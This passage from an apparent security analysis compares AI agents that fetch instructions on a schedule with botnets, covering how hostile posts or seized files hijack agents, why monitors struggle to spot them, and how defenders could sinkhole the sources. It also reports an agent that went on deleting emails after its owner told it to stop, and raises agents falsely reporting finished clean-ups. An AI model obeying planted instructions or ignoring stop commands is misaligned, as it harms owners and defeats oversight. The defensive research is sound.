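Deletion also requires the host's cooperation. Twitter and OpenAI had no part in the attacks and had good reason to stop them. But if a skill's publisher turns hostile, the instructions may be on the publisher's own website, and defenders would have to go to the domain registrar, the hosting company or a court.

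Accounts also come back after they are removed. Zenity Labs used several accounts for its Moltbook campaign, despite the site's limits on how often new accounts can post. Sharing information about malicious content would help less than it does with malware, because agents may reword orders as they pass them on, as some did in the AgentWorm experiments. A search for exact copies would miss many of the reworded orders.

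An ordinary loop, however, has no backup channel. Criminals built alternatives into Nazario's bot because they expected to lose accounts, but an owner who adds Moltbook to a checklist has no reason to add a second source. Taking one source offline could therefore cut off every agent that relies on it, unless an earlier order has already redirected them.

### What changes when the reader is an agent

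Agents can follow orders written in plain English, so an attacker doesn't need to encode them. Kartaltepe and colleagues could detect bot commands by their odd spacing and long strings of characters, but a plain-English order would look like the 4,000 ordinary messages in their test. A detector for Moltbook would have to judge what a post means, which would be difficult because agents there constantly give one another advice and suggest things to try.

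Even an accurate detector would flag mostly harmless posts if hostile ones were rare. Suppose 100 posts in a million contain a hostile order, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless posts. It would flag 90 hostile posts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged post in a hundred would be hostile. Moltbook could hold back all the flagged posts automatically, but that would silence many harmless agents. If people reviewed the flagged posts before they were published, delays would matter less than they do for posts already on display, but the review would take considerable work.

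Commands written in plain language are easier to investigate, though. Microsoft had to reverse-engineer SesameOp to learn how it encrypted its commands, but an owner who finds a hostile order in an agent's transcript can read it, and can remove a hostile line from the checklist with a text editor.

The software that reads the orders is also legitimate, so investigators don't have the malware that most of this research started from. Yao and colleagues traced malware to the accounts it used, and that link was their proof when they asked companies to remove something. A hijacked OpenClaw agent runs the same program as every other OpenClaw agent. The address it polls is in a checklist on the owner's machine, and no antivirus company will receive a suspicious file that leads to it. Unless the owner reads the checklist or the transcript and reports what is there, the company hosting the orders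 may never get a complaint.

Kartaltepe and colleagues' detector for users' computers would have similar trouble. An agent on a heartbeat runs in the background without anyone at the keyboard, so it resembles a bot even when it is doing what its owner wants. If it reads plain text from Moltbook and downloads nothing suspicious, the detector won't flag it, whether the text is harmless or hostile. If it downloads a compressed skill package, the detector may flag it in either case. Microsoft's search has the same weakness, since a legitimate agent that uses OpenAI's models will also contact the API every day. Telling a legitimate agent from a bot requires information about what it does after it reads the text.

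The largest difference with AI agents is that almost any post can act as an order. Nazario's bots ignored ordinary sentences and took commands only from accounts named in their code, so the operator lost control when those accounts closed. Agents on Moltbook read the newest posts, whoever wrote them. Closing a hostile account stops its owner only until they open another, and any other user can still post text for the same agents to read.

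Even a well-meant post can be dangerous. Someone might share a tip about changing an agent's settings, and hundreds of agents might apply it on machines where it does damage. A moderator who looked only for criminals would leave that post up. Moltbook would have to judge what agents are likely to do after reading a post, which differs from enforcing ordinary forum rules. It suspended Zenity Labs' account for posting the same text twice, not for trying to send agents to an outside page.

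## Detecting a compromised agent among agents that all poll

A bot has to contact its command channel, so defenders can look for that contact without recognising the malware or knowing the channel's address. One method searches for traffic at regular intervals, and another searches for groups of machines that do the same thing at the same time. Both depend on most other traffic coming from people, who act irregularly. Agents that poll on a schedule can produce the same patterns without being compromised, so defenders also need to know what an agent reads and what it does next.

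### Finding regular traffic

To look for a regular pattern, a monitor divides time into equal slots and counts a computer's contacts with one server in each slot. This gives a series of numbers, X(t). The monitor then shifts a copy of the series by d slots and measures how well the copy matches the original. This measure is the autocorrelation:

R(d) = Σ (X(t) − μ)(X(t − d) − μ) / Σ (X(t) − μ)²

Here μ is the average of the series, and the sum in the numerator covers only the slots where the original and the shifted copy overlap. R is 1 when there is no shift and rises again when the shift equals the interval between contacts.

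Suppose a computer contacts a server every two hours. Over six hours, in half-hour slots, the series is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25, so each contact is 0.75 above it and each empty slot is 0.25 below. The lower sum, which adds the squares of these differences, is 2.25.

| Shift | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.31 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

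The highest peak is at two hours, which is the interval between contacts. A smaller peak appears at four hours because four is a multiple of two. If the three contacts had instead fallen in the first, third and tenth slots, no shift would have given a value above 0.25.

Fourier analysis finds the same patterns by splitting the series into waves of different frequencies and measuring the strength of each. A contact every 30 minutes produces a strong wave at 48 cycles a day.

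*BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) looked for beaconing in a company with more than 130,000 computers. It applied eight filtering steps to over 30 billion records of web activity, collected over five months, to remove legitimate traffic and leave the suspicious cases for investigators.

*MORTON* (Tzaban, Daihes and colleagues, 2020) explains that BAYWATCH pairs each computer with each site it contacts, discards the pairs whose site has a good reputation, and tests the timing of the rest. To rule out chance, BAYWATCH shuffles each pair's records, typically 100 times, and checks whether the real series is more regular than the shuffled ones. Nikkhah Nasab's master's thesis on BAYWATCH describes using Fourier analysis to find possible intervals and autocorrelation to verify them.

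Tzaban and colleagues compared BAYWATCH with their own system, MORTON, on a week of site lookups from 16,000 company computers, adding artificial bot traffic to some of them. Both systems scored above 0.85 at recognising ordinary beaconing, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the bots moved from one site to another in stages, BAYWATCH scored below 0.72 because it examines each site separately. MORTON, which combines all of a computer's lookups into one series, still scored above 0.85. Detecting bots that change sites would help with agents, because a hijacked instruction file can send them to a new address for further orders.

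Legitimate software also contacts servers at regular intervals. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) used autocorrelation to look for this regularity in three recordings of normal web traffic, each one to three hours long, and reported 52 false alarms among 7,289 servers. One came from computers that kept checking a bus timetable. The method caught bots that polled at fixed intervals from five seconds to ten minutes, even with small random delays, but missed a bot that waited a random time between contacts.

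### Finding machines that act alike

BotSniffer's main method groups the computers that contact the same server and watches for responses to a command, so it doesn't depend on regular timing. A response can be a chat message or an activity such as scanning other computers, sending spam or downloading a program. If more than half the group responds in the same time window, BotSniffer counts that as evidence of a botnet. It can also compare the wording of chat messages by counting the two-character sequences they share.

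One joint response could be a coincidence, so BotSniffer keeps a running score. θ₁ is the probability of a joint response if the group is a botnet, and θ₀ is the probability if it is not. A joint response adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) to the score. A window in which only a few computers respond adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative.

With θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₀ = 0.15, chosen for illustration, the score rises by 1.67 after each joint response and falls by 1.45 otherwise. Gu and colleagues aimed for 0.5% false alarms and 1% missed botnets, which puts the alarm threshold at ln(0.99/0.005), or 5.29. Four joint responses in a row would raise an alarm.

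BotSniffer detected the botnet in all eight test recordings, including the one with random timing. In about 189 days of normal chat traffic, it raised 11 false alarms among 6,848 servers. All 11 came from an extra test for networks with only one infected computer, not from comparing groups.

Those results depended on people rarely acting in unison. Agents that follow Moltbook's heartbeat file all check their messages, read the feed and vote, and a legitimate change to the file could make them all start doing something new. Their responses also spread over a full polling interval, so the time window would have to be at least 30 minutes for agents on the current schedule and four hours for those on the old one.

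The method could still catch orders whose effects few owners would want. If 40 agents in a company began scanning its internal network within the same half hour, an administrator would have good reason to investigate.

### Why polling says little about an agent

Both BAYWATCH and MORTON filter out traffic to trusted sites. In an example from Tzaban and colleagues, a site is trusted if it is among the 100,000 most popular or if at least 30% of an organisation's computers contact it. A widely used instruction source could meet either condition, and the system would then discard its traffic before testing the timing. If the administrator removed the filter, the system could flag every healthy agent that polled the source.

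The agents also keep contacting the same address at the same interval after someone takes over the source and alters the file. Network monitoring would show a difference only if the new text changed what the agents did, for instance by sending them to another server, as in Agent Commander.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, had a similar problem finding agents that employees run without permission. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but contact different services. One test agent was a Python script that connected to Anthropic's service and ran commands. Its twin was the same script connected to a public index of software packages. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot tell the two apart.

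Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules that flag a program if it has an encrypted web connection and starts a command line. Both rules flagged four of the nine harmless programs: all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program contacts. It flagged none of the nine and found all 12 test agents in most runs.

A hijacked OpenClaw agent can be even harder to distinguish from a healthy one because both may also contact the same services. An administrator can use Agent Detector to find where OpenClaw is running, but not to determine whose instructions it is following.

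Rarity makes the problem worse for compromised agents, as it does for hostile posts on Moltbook. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 agents and 50 are compromised. A detector that catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones would produce about 48 true alerts and 100 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be false. If it wrongly flagged 1% of healthy agents at each of 48 daily heartbeats, it would produce nearly 4,800 false alerts a day.

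Combining independent signals can greatly reduce false alerts. If a second check confirmed 80% of the true alerts but only 5% of the false ones, about 38 true alerts and five false ones would remain. Two signals are rarely independent, though, because an unusual but legitimate task could trigger both.

This example applies to agents that attackers hijack one at a time, such as through malicious emails. Taking over a shared instruction source exposes every agent that reads it, so one confirmed case can alert investigators that the whole fleet is at risk.

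### What each observer can see

No single party sees everything that a hijacked agent does. The table lists the signs each party could look for and why each sign might be harmless.

| Observer | Possible signs of hijacking | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or administrator of the machine | Changed checklist or skill files, new scheduled tasks, tool use unrelated to the owner's requests | The owner or agent made a useful change |
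| Network administrator | New destinations or uploads soon after a fetch | The agent has a new task |
| Operator of the instruction source | A sudden edit, or one new text going to many agents | An honest update |
| AI company that supplies the model | The same unusual order in requests from many accounts | Many agents use the same skill or file |

### On the agent's machine

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) mapped the traces that OpenClaw leaves on a Linux computer. They copied the disk after each action and compared consecutive copies. They found the heartbeat checklist and custom skills in the agent's workspace, and scheduled jobs in a separate file, with a history of each job's runs. The session transcript is the richest source because it records each tool call with its arguments and result. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar checklist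 entry can often use the transcript to trace what the agent did after reading that entry.

The evidence has gaps, though. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, so an investigator has to compare them with the transcript before then. A tool call that appears only in the logs suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. The transcript leaves out changes that a person or another program makes directly to the agent's files. OpenClaw's job file doesn't include tasks in the operating system's scheduler, such as the Windows task in Zenity Labs' demonstration, so an investigator has to check both.

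A file monitor can detect direct changes to files by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one and comparing it with the current version's. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such a monitor for OpenClaw's main configuration file and for AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, which hold standing instructions. The paper doesn't list HEARTBEAT.md among the protected files, so anyone using ClawKeeper to guard a polling agent should check whether it covers that checklist. Even if it does, the monitor would miss a takeover of the remote source, because the checklist would still contain the same address.

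ClawKeeper also includes a second agent, the Watcher, which receives a live record of the first agent's conversation and tool calls. If the Watcher judges an action unsafe, it signals the first agent to pause and ask the user for confirmation. This could catch a harmful order from a trusted source, because the Watcher evaluates the action the agent is about to take. But the Watcher is itself an OpenClaw agent that depends on a model's judgement, and during an overnight heartbeat the user may not be there to answer.

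Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks in seven categories, using GLM-5 as the model. It stopped 85% to 90% in each category, while the other tools they tested stopped 45% to 70% in the categories they covered. Each category had only 20 attacks, so a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate as low as 68%. Because all 140 cases were attacks, the test didn't measure how often ClawKeeper interrupts harmless work.

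The security company Elastic offers a simpler check, a rule called *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* that raises an alert when OpenClaw starts a command line, a scripting language such as Python, or one of several system tools that attackers often misuse. The rule runs every five minutes and gives its alerts medium severity. Elastic says legitimate work can trigger it, and suggests adding exceptions if an organisation has approved OpenClaw.

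OpenClaw is largely meant for running commands, so the rule is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for identifying hijacked agents. It would also miss an order that the agent could carry out without starting any of those programs, such as posting spam through a built-in tool. Elastic gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the rule. Neither the rule nor ClawKeeper appears to have been independently tested.

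An attacker with full control of the machine can also interfere with anything that runs on it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) notes that programs can alter OpenClaw's logs after it has written them. Immediately copying each entry to another machine would preserve those written before the compromise, but the compromised machine could still send false ones afterward. *ClawGuard* (2026) proposes measuring the computer's electromagnetic emissions with a separate radio receiver and comparing them with the work the agent is supposed to be doing. This doesn't rely on the computer's own logs, but an attacker could still disguise the workload or jam the signal, and few owners are likely to install a receiver.

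### On the network

A network administrator can look for changes in what an agent does after it fetches its instructions. If an agent that normally contacts Moltbook and its AI provider uploads a large file to an unfamiliar address a minute after a fetch, it is worth investigating. The upload is more informative than the fetch, because uncompromised agents make the same fetch every half hour.

Network records can also reveal activity that is missing from the agent's conversation. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for the time in India and the agent called a clock tool. GPT-4.1, used as a detector, classified the session as harmless because the conversation looked normal. The network trace showed a burst of requests to a device on the internal network, a pattern that matched an attempt to copy the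 device's configuration. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often network records would expose an attack.

Researchers have also trained detectors on the sequence of an agent's tool calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) recommends testing these detectors on tasks that didn't appear in their training data. Otherwise a detector could test well by recognising tasks it was trained on, then fail when an owner gives the agent a new one.

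Network records don't show which program made a request or, if the traffic is encrypted, which file it fetched. Combining them with logs from the machine would help connect a particular fetch to the upload that followed.

### At the instruction source and the AI company

The operator of an instruction source can see each edit to the file and who made it. An edit from an unfamiliar account, or one that bypasses the usual review, would be a strong warning sign. If the site keeps access records, the operator can also estimate how many agents have fetched the new version.

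Outsiders can watch a public file too. If a security company downloaded Moltbook's heartbeat file every minute and compared fingerprints, it would notice a change before more than about 3% of agents on a 30-minute schedule had fetched the new text. Someone would still have to judge whether the change was hostile, but reading one file is far easier than reading the transcripts of 10,000 agents. This would miss text that the server sent only to some visitors, so the company should also compare its copy with what real agents receive.

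A forum is harder to watch because new posts appear constantly. Its operator could look for a post after which many agents behave in similar, unusual ways. But the operator can see only what agents do on the forum, so they would miss a post that made agents send private files elsewhere.

An AI company can see both the text an agent has fetched and the action its model chooses. BotSniffer groups computers that contact the same server, and the company could apply the same idea to accounts that receive the same text. Suppose a new passage appeared in requests from 300 accounts within an hour, and the model responded to many of them by trying to collect passwords. That pattern would be much stronger evidence of compromise than either the shared text or one attempted theft alone.

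Flagging agents for shared text alone would produce many false alarms, because every healthy agent that reads Moltbook's heartbeat file sends the same text to its model. The company would have to look for a new passage together with a suspicious action. BotSniffer compares character sequences, but the company would also need to compare meanings to catch reworded orders.

Each company would also see only part of a fleet. Agents that follow the same instruction source may use models from different companies, and agents whose models run on their owners' computers send no requests to any of them. Companies could catch exact copies of an order by exchanging fingerprints of suspicious text, without sharing whole conversations.

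### Private logs, rare check-ins and customised agents

The most useful logs are also the most intrusive, because an agent's transcript can contain its owner's emails, files and passwords as well as the orders it has followed. Liu and colleagues propose running the Watcher either on the owner's machine or on a remote server. Running it locally keeps the data private but roughly doubles the computing load. A single remote Watcher can supervise many agents, but it receives information from all their sessions.

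Collecting only network traffic still poses a privacy problem. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper can identify which agents a person uses from the size and timing of encrypted messages, and infer personal characteristics from that use. Agent Detector is more restrained. It never reads content, and when it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

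Detectors have less data on agents that poll infrequently. Elastic's software for detecting beaconing examines a six-hour period by default. An agent that polls every half hour makes about 12 contacts in that time, but one that polls every four hours makes only one or two, too few to establish a pattern. An administrator can extend the period, but the software then has to process more data and takes longer to produce a result.

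Canale and Soulis had the same difficulty when they scanned the machine itself. They ran an agent that opened a brief connection every ten seconds, scanned for it 40 times at random moments, and found it 15 times. An hourly scan would often miss an agent that works for a minute in every half hour. Continuous recording would catch more but also collect more information about the owner.

Customisation makes it hard to define normal behaviour. Owners add skills, change schedules and give their agents new jobs, and the agents can edit their own instructions. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) reports that one development team had relied on monitoring designed for ordinary applications. Those applications offer a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent can write and run new code in response to what it reads.

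Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour would allow for some of these differences, but it would still flag many legitimate changes. Replaying an instruction wouldn't always show whether the agent is compromised because, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, the same input may not produce the same actions twice. A company whose agents all use the same approved skills and checklist has a much easier task, because it can investigate any machine that differs from the rest. A home user who has customised an agent may be the only person who can tell whether a new checklist entry belongs there.

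## Seizing the instruction source and sinkholing the fleet

Once defenders know that someone has taken over an instruction source, they can clean up the agents one at a time or deal with the source that all of them read. If an honest publisher still controls the domain, restoring the old file may be enough. Defenders have to seize the source if the publisher is hostile or has let the domain lapse. Police and security companies have seized botnet command channels for years, and have sometimes used them to send the bots new orders.

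### The steps of a takedown

Investigators first list every address through which the operator can reach the bots. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes rza, a tool that helps with this. It starts with domains known to belong to a botnet and uses a historical record of which domains led to which internet addresses to find the servers they have pointed to, and then other domains that led to the same servers. Innocent sites can share a server with criminals, so rza drops very popular domains and marks those with a bad reputation or a link to known malware.

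The tool also runs samples of the malware while making the malware's servers seem offline. A bot with no backup plan keeps trying the same addresses, and one with a short backup list tries a few more. If doubling the length of the run turns up many more addresses, the bot is probably generating domain names by formula or looking for other bots on a peer-to-peer network. This test classified 97% of 595 samples correctly, though the team had used those samples to design its rules.

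Fuller, Yao and colleagues (2025) started with a single malware sample and found 13 previously unknown dead drops, which are posts on public websites that malware reads to find out where to connect.

Next, defenders need legal authority. In April 2011 the US government filed a civil complaint against 13 unidentified people who ran Coreflood, a botnet that stole bank logins. According to Krebs on Security (2011), the government obtained permission to seize 29 domain names and a restraining order that let it send commands to the infected computers. Companies can also sue. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* reports that Microsoft has used civil complaints to seize servers. Later American operations have relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country if a computer crime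 has damaged machines in at least five court districts.

Defenders then take over all the domains, servers and accounts at once, so that the operator can't use a surviving one to move the bots elsewhere. They point the seized domains at a sinkhole, count the machines that make contact and arrange for someone to warn the owners. In the Coreflood case, the FBI gave internet providers the IP addresses of infected customers and a notice to pass on. It contacted organisations directly if public records linked them to an IP address. Those organisations included about 17 state and local agencies, 20 hospital or health care companies and hundreds of businesses.

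Finally, someone has to keep the sinkhole running for as long as infected machines keep calling.

### Why partial takedowns fail

Nadji and colleagues used rza to examine three of Microsoft's takedowns, comparing lookups for the domains Microsoft had targeted with lookups for related domains. The worst result came from 3322.org, a domain with many subdomains, some of which served botnets. In 2012 Microsoft took over the system that directed traffic for all the subdomains and sent traffic for those it considered malicious to a sinkhole. Domains that shared servers with the sinkholed subdomains and had links to known malware drew nearly 14 times as many lookups. Microsoft's system also kept directing traffic to the malicious subdomains it had missed, so their operators got more reliable service than before.

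The 14-fold figure is only a rough measure of what Microsoft missed, because rza classifies domains partly by the other domains associated with them. Even so, the 3322.org case is a useful precedent for instruction sources on shared sites. Defenders can take over individual subdomains and leave the rest working, but they need a complete list of the hostile ones.

When Microsoft took down a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit, traffic to another organisation's sinkhole dropped, which suggests that the two were competing for the same domains. Microsoft also began diverting domains before the date in the court order, and diverted some that the order did not list. Nadji and colleagues propose an arbitration process like the one for trademark disputes over domain names. They expect it to be cheaper and faster than court, and it would give defenders a place to coordinate.

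The takedown of Kelihos, a spam botnet, disabled all the domains Microsoft had targeted. But the malware could also communicate peer to peer, which may have helped the botnet return.

Nadji and colleagues then tested 45 active botnets and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by seizing domains alone. They found that 17 of those 42 had a fixed set of backup domains, which a takedown would also have to include. The other three used peer-to-peer networks or generated new domain names. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, eventually generated 50,000 names a day. A coalition of companies and researchers had to register or block them before the worm's operators could use one. Two small mistakes in March 2009 let the operators back in long enough to update some of the bots.

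Operators can also regain a seized domain without any technical skill. The people behind Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, bribed a registrar to return their domain.

An ordinary agent loop is easier to cut off than most of these botnets because it fetches instructions from only one source. If the attacker's first order added another, investigators would have to find the second address too, but they could read it in the hostile text without reverse-engineering any malware.

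### How long the sinkhole has to run

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied almost six years of records from the Conficker sinkhole and found that nearly a million machines were still infected, although the botnet's operators had abandoned it years earlier. They counted the IP addresses seen each hour to limit double counting of machines whose addresses changed.

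After Conficker's peak, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a botnet takes about a year and a half to halve and five years to shrink by nine-tenths. Infections did not decline measurably faster in the several countries that had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims seem to have been less likely than other people to replace their computers. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others were soon reinfected.

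Asghari and colleagues argue that Conficker still mattered after it was sinkholed, though some providers may have decided otherwise. They say a machine that still has Conficker is probably open to other malware. Over six weeks in 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. A day-by-day comparison, which is less prone to errors from changing addresses, found a 6% overlap. They recommend long-term funding for sinkholes.

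An abandoned channel can be very cheap to take over, for criminals as well as defenders. PlugX, spying malware used by Chinese state hackers, kept contacting an internet address that its operators no longer held. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Over six months, about 2.5 million different IP addresses contacted it, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

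Forgotten agents may disappear faster than forgotten Windows computers, because every heartbeat that calls a commercial model costs money. But antivirus software won't remove a checklist entry that the owner added, so a sinkhole for agents might also have to run for years, with someone renewing the domain before it expires.

### Sinkholes that send orders

A silent sinkhole accepts connections and returns no commands. The malware stays on the machine, but its operator can't direct it. Defenders can also answer in the operator's place. This has a more immediate effect, but it changes what happens on computers without their owners' consent. American authorities used this method against Coreflood, Qakbot and PlugX, and police in other countries used it against Emotet.

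The US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) describes how the government seized five Coreflood command servers and set up substitutes. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, a substitute sent a command that stopped the malware from running. The software on the substitutes could send only that command, according to Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, then contacted a substitute and received another stop command. The government planned to uninstall it only for identified victims who gave written consent.

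In the ten days from 13 April, contacts from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States. They also fell by more than 75% abroad, where the government sent no stop commands, so most of the decline probably had other causes. Coreflood could no longer update itself, which allowed antivirus companies to catch up, and some owners had received warnings. But the comparison begins a day after the first stop commands, so it leaves out any immediate effect. The commands also gave victims time to investigate. One hospital network found that about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers were infected, and it did not have to rush to stop data from leaking out.

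Coreflood bots obeyed the takedown commands because they did not check who had sent them. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets do check the sender.

Emotet, which installed other criminals' malware, encrypted its communications. In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced an update file on servers they controlled. Infected computers that downloaded the replacement received new encryption keys and a list of police servers, so the criminals could no longer reach those computers. The FBI obtained search warrants for the infected computers in the United States. In its *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), the US Department of Justice asked for another two weeks because thousands of those computers had not yet received the file.

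Emotet's bots checked in about every 15 minutes, but after more than three weeks only about 2,000 American computers had received the file, although investigators had identified over 45,000 as infected. There is no explanation for the gap in the application. Investigators based the 45,000 figure on internet addresses recorded over nearly ten months, so some were probably duplicates, and other machines may have been switched off or already clean. The polling interval therefore sets only an upper limit on how fast an order can spread, and the actual speed may be far lower. A police update later triggered Emotet's removal on 25 April, from roughly one million computers worldwide according to SecurityWeek.

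Qakbot's operators sold ransomware gangs access to the computers it infected. In its application for a warrant, the US Department of Justice (2023) estimated that Qakbot had infected 700,000 computers, including 200,000 in the United States. Some of the infected computers relayed messages for the rest. The FBI planned to give these relays a new encryption key, which would lock the criminals out, and redirect them to its own server. Infected computers tried to make contact every one to four minutes, and when they did, the FBI's server would have them download a program to uninstall Qakbot.

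The FBI had tested the uninstaller and checked its code for side effects. The bureau asked for 14 days to distribute it and for permission to wait 30 days before telling the owners, so that the criminals would not learn of the investigation. The uninstaller removed only Qakbot and left behind any ransomware or password stealers that Qakbot had installed. The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* confirms that the FBI redirected the traffic and sent the uninstaller.

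Sekoia discovered that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted PlugX's command server since September 2023, according to Schneier (2025), *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*.

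Sekoia let governments in other countries decide whether to clean the computers there. Officials could log in to a website, choose networks in their own country and start the clean-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the sinkhole sent 59,475 clean-up payloads to 5,539 addresses. The sinkhole couldn't reach copies of PlugX on offline networks or unplugged USB sticks.

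Finding a usable clean-up command can take a lot of expert work. TechRadar's *Security researchers develop automated malware removal that works like a vaccine* describes ECHO, a tool that researchers at Georgia Tech built to automate it. ECHO works out how malware installs new code, then checks whether defenders could use the same route to disable it. It found a usable route in 523 of 702 Android malware samples. Depending on the sample, defenders could remove the malware or only warn the user. They would still need legal permission to do either.

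### What a seized source could return to agents

Defenders wouldn't need ECHO to send an order to a fetch-and-follow loop, because the loop gets its updates from a text file. An agent with the Moltbook entry has the same weakness as Coreflood, since it accepts whatever comes from the right address. Defenders who seized an instruction source could return an empty file, a notice for the owner, or an instruction to stop and remove the task.

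An empty file is the least intrusive choice because agents get no new orders and nothing changes on their owners' machines. But the entry stays in the checklist, so the agents would obey whoever controlled the domain next. An error message could be riskier, because an agent that can't find its instructions might look for a copy elsewhere. The HalluSquatting experiments showed how often agents guess the wrong address.

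Even a silent sinkhole can collect sensitive information, because agents may include login tokens or private messages in their requests. The sinkhole's operator doesn't need to keep these. In the Coreflood case, the government promised to use only the internet address, network port and time of each contact, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011).

A notice could tell owners what had happened and how to remove the entry, but the agent would read it first. OpenClaw doesn't deliver heartbeat messages to any chat app by default, so the owner might never see the notice. The agent might also carry out the removal steps itself, which would make the notice a stop instruction. Defenders could avoid both problems by sending warnings through internet providers or to the email addresses that owners gave when they registered, although some owners would probably mistake the warnings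 for phishing.

### Whether to tell agents to stop

A stop instruction or an empty file would cut off new orders to every active agent at its next check, even if the agent's owner ignores warnings. The Conficker case suggests that many owners would ignore them. A stop instruction could also remove the checklist entry, so that nobody could use it later, and undo changes that agents had already made on the attacker's orders.

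The instruction would itself be unauthorised, because owners agreed to take instructions from the publisher, and a security company that seizes the domain has no more permission from them than the attacker had. A court order could supply legal authority, but the American precedents don't fit agents neatly. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers computers that a crime has damaged. A computer would probably count as damaged if a hostile instruction altered its owner's files. If the agent fetched the instruction but refused it, the computer seems no more damaged than one whose browser opened the same page.

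The instruction could also reach agents in countries that had not approved it. Agents in more than 70 countries may have visited Zenity Labs' page, and a public website normally serves the same file to every visitor. Defenders could follow the Coreflood example and send the instruction only to IP addresses in countries that had given approval.

It is also hard to predict how agents would respond to a stop instruction from a seized source, and there appears to be no published test of this. The FBI could test its Qakbot uninstaller because the malware ran the same way on every machine, but the same sentence can have different effects on different models. The closest evidence is discouraging. Xu and colleagues told agents that they could delete suspicious entries from their stored instructions, and none did. Agents don't always obey their owners either. Prakash's *Why Your AI Agent Needs a Kill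 Switch That Actually Works* describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted more than 200 emails and continued after its owner typed commands to stop.

The agents that most need cleaning have already obeyed one hostile instruction, so they may be more likely than average to obey another unexpected one. An attacker could prevent them from obeying it by telling them to ignore later changes to the file.

Agents that tried to comply might still act differently. The task might be in the heartbeat checklist on one machine, a cron job on another and the operating system's scheduler on a third. An agent might delete only the hostile line, or it might delete the whole checklist, including its owner's other tasks. An agent in a sandbox might be unable to change the real file but report that it had.

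Developers could train models to obey notices from the police or security companies, but criminals would then copy the notices. They could use the copies to switch off agents that a company relied on, or to get agents to install something harmful disguised as an official clean-up.

Owners could solve much of this problem by agreeing, when they set up a loop, that a named organisation may pause it in an emergency. The organisation would sign the pause message with a cryptographic key, and the harness would check the signature and turn off the timer without passing the message to the model. Someone who stole the key could pause the fleet but couldn't give it other orders. A pause is also easier to reverse than a deletion. The US government made a similar distinction with Coreflood when it stopped the malware under a court order but required written consent to remove it.

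Without such an arrangement, defenders should by default serve an empty file and send warnings through other channels. A plain-language stop instruction would be justified only if agents were causing serious harm that an empty file could not end. Before sending one, defenders should test the wording on the models most common in the fleet and get a court's approval.

### A hypothetical seizure

Suppose 10,000 agents fetch an instruction file from one domain every 30 minutes while they are online. An attacker has controlled the file for two hours when, at noon, defenders take over the domain and replace the file with an empty one. The table divides the fleet into four groups, using illustrative numbers.

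| Agents | Number | At 12:30 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, with no lasting changes | 7,000 | Have fetched the empty file | Get no orders while defenders keep the domain |
| Offline since before the attack | 1,500 | Still offline | Fetch the empty file when they return |
| Added a second source on the attacker's orders | 1,000 | Still take new orders from the attacker | Continue until defenders seize the second source |
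| Copied hostile orders into local files | 500 | Still carry out the old orders | Continue until someone cleans the files |

The seizure therefore stops 70% of the fleet within one interval. In practice, some agents would take longer, because computers can cache a domain's old address for minutes or hours after it changes.

The 1,500 offline agents might return the next morning or six months later. An empty file protects them whenever they come back, if defenders still hold the domain. Defenders might not be able to serve a stop instruction for that long if they needed a warrant to do so, since the Emotet and Qakbot warrant applications each asked for only 14 days.

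If investigators had also found the second address in the hostile text and seized it at noon, the 1,000 agents with a second source would have stopped getting orders by 12:30 too, assuming they checked it as often as the first. Neither seizure would affect the 500 agents with altered files, because their orders are stored on their own machines.

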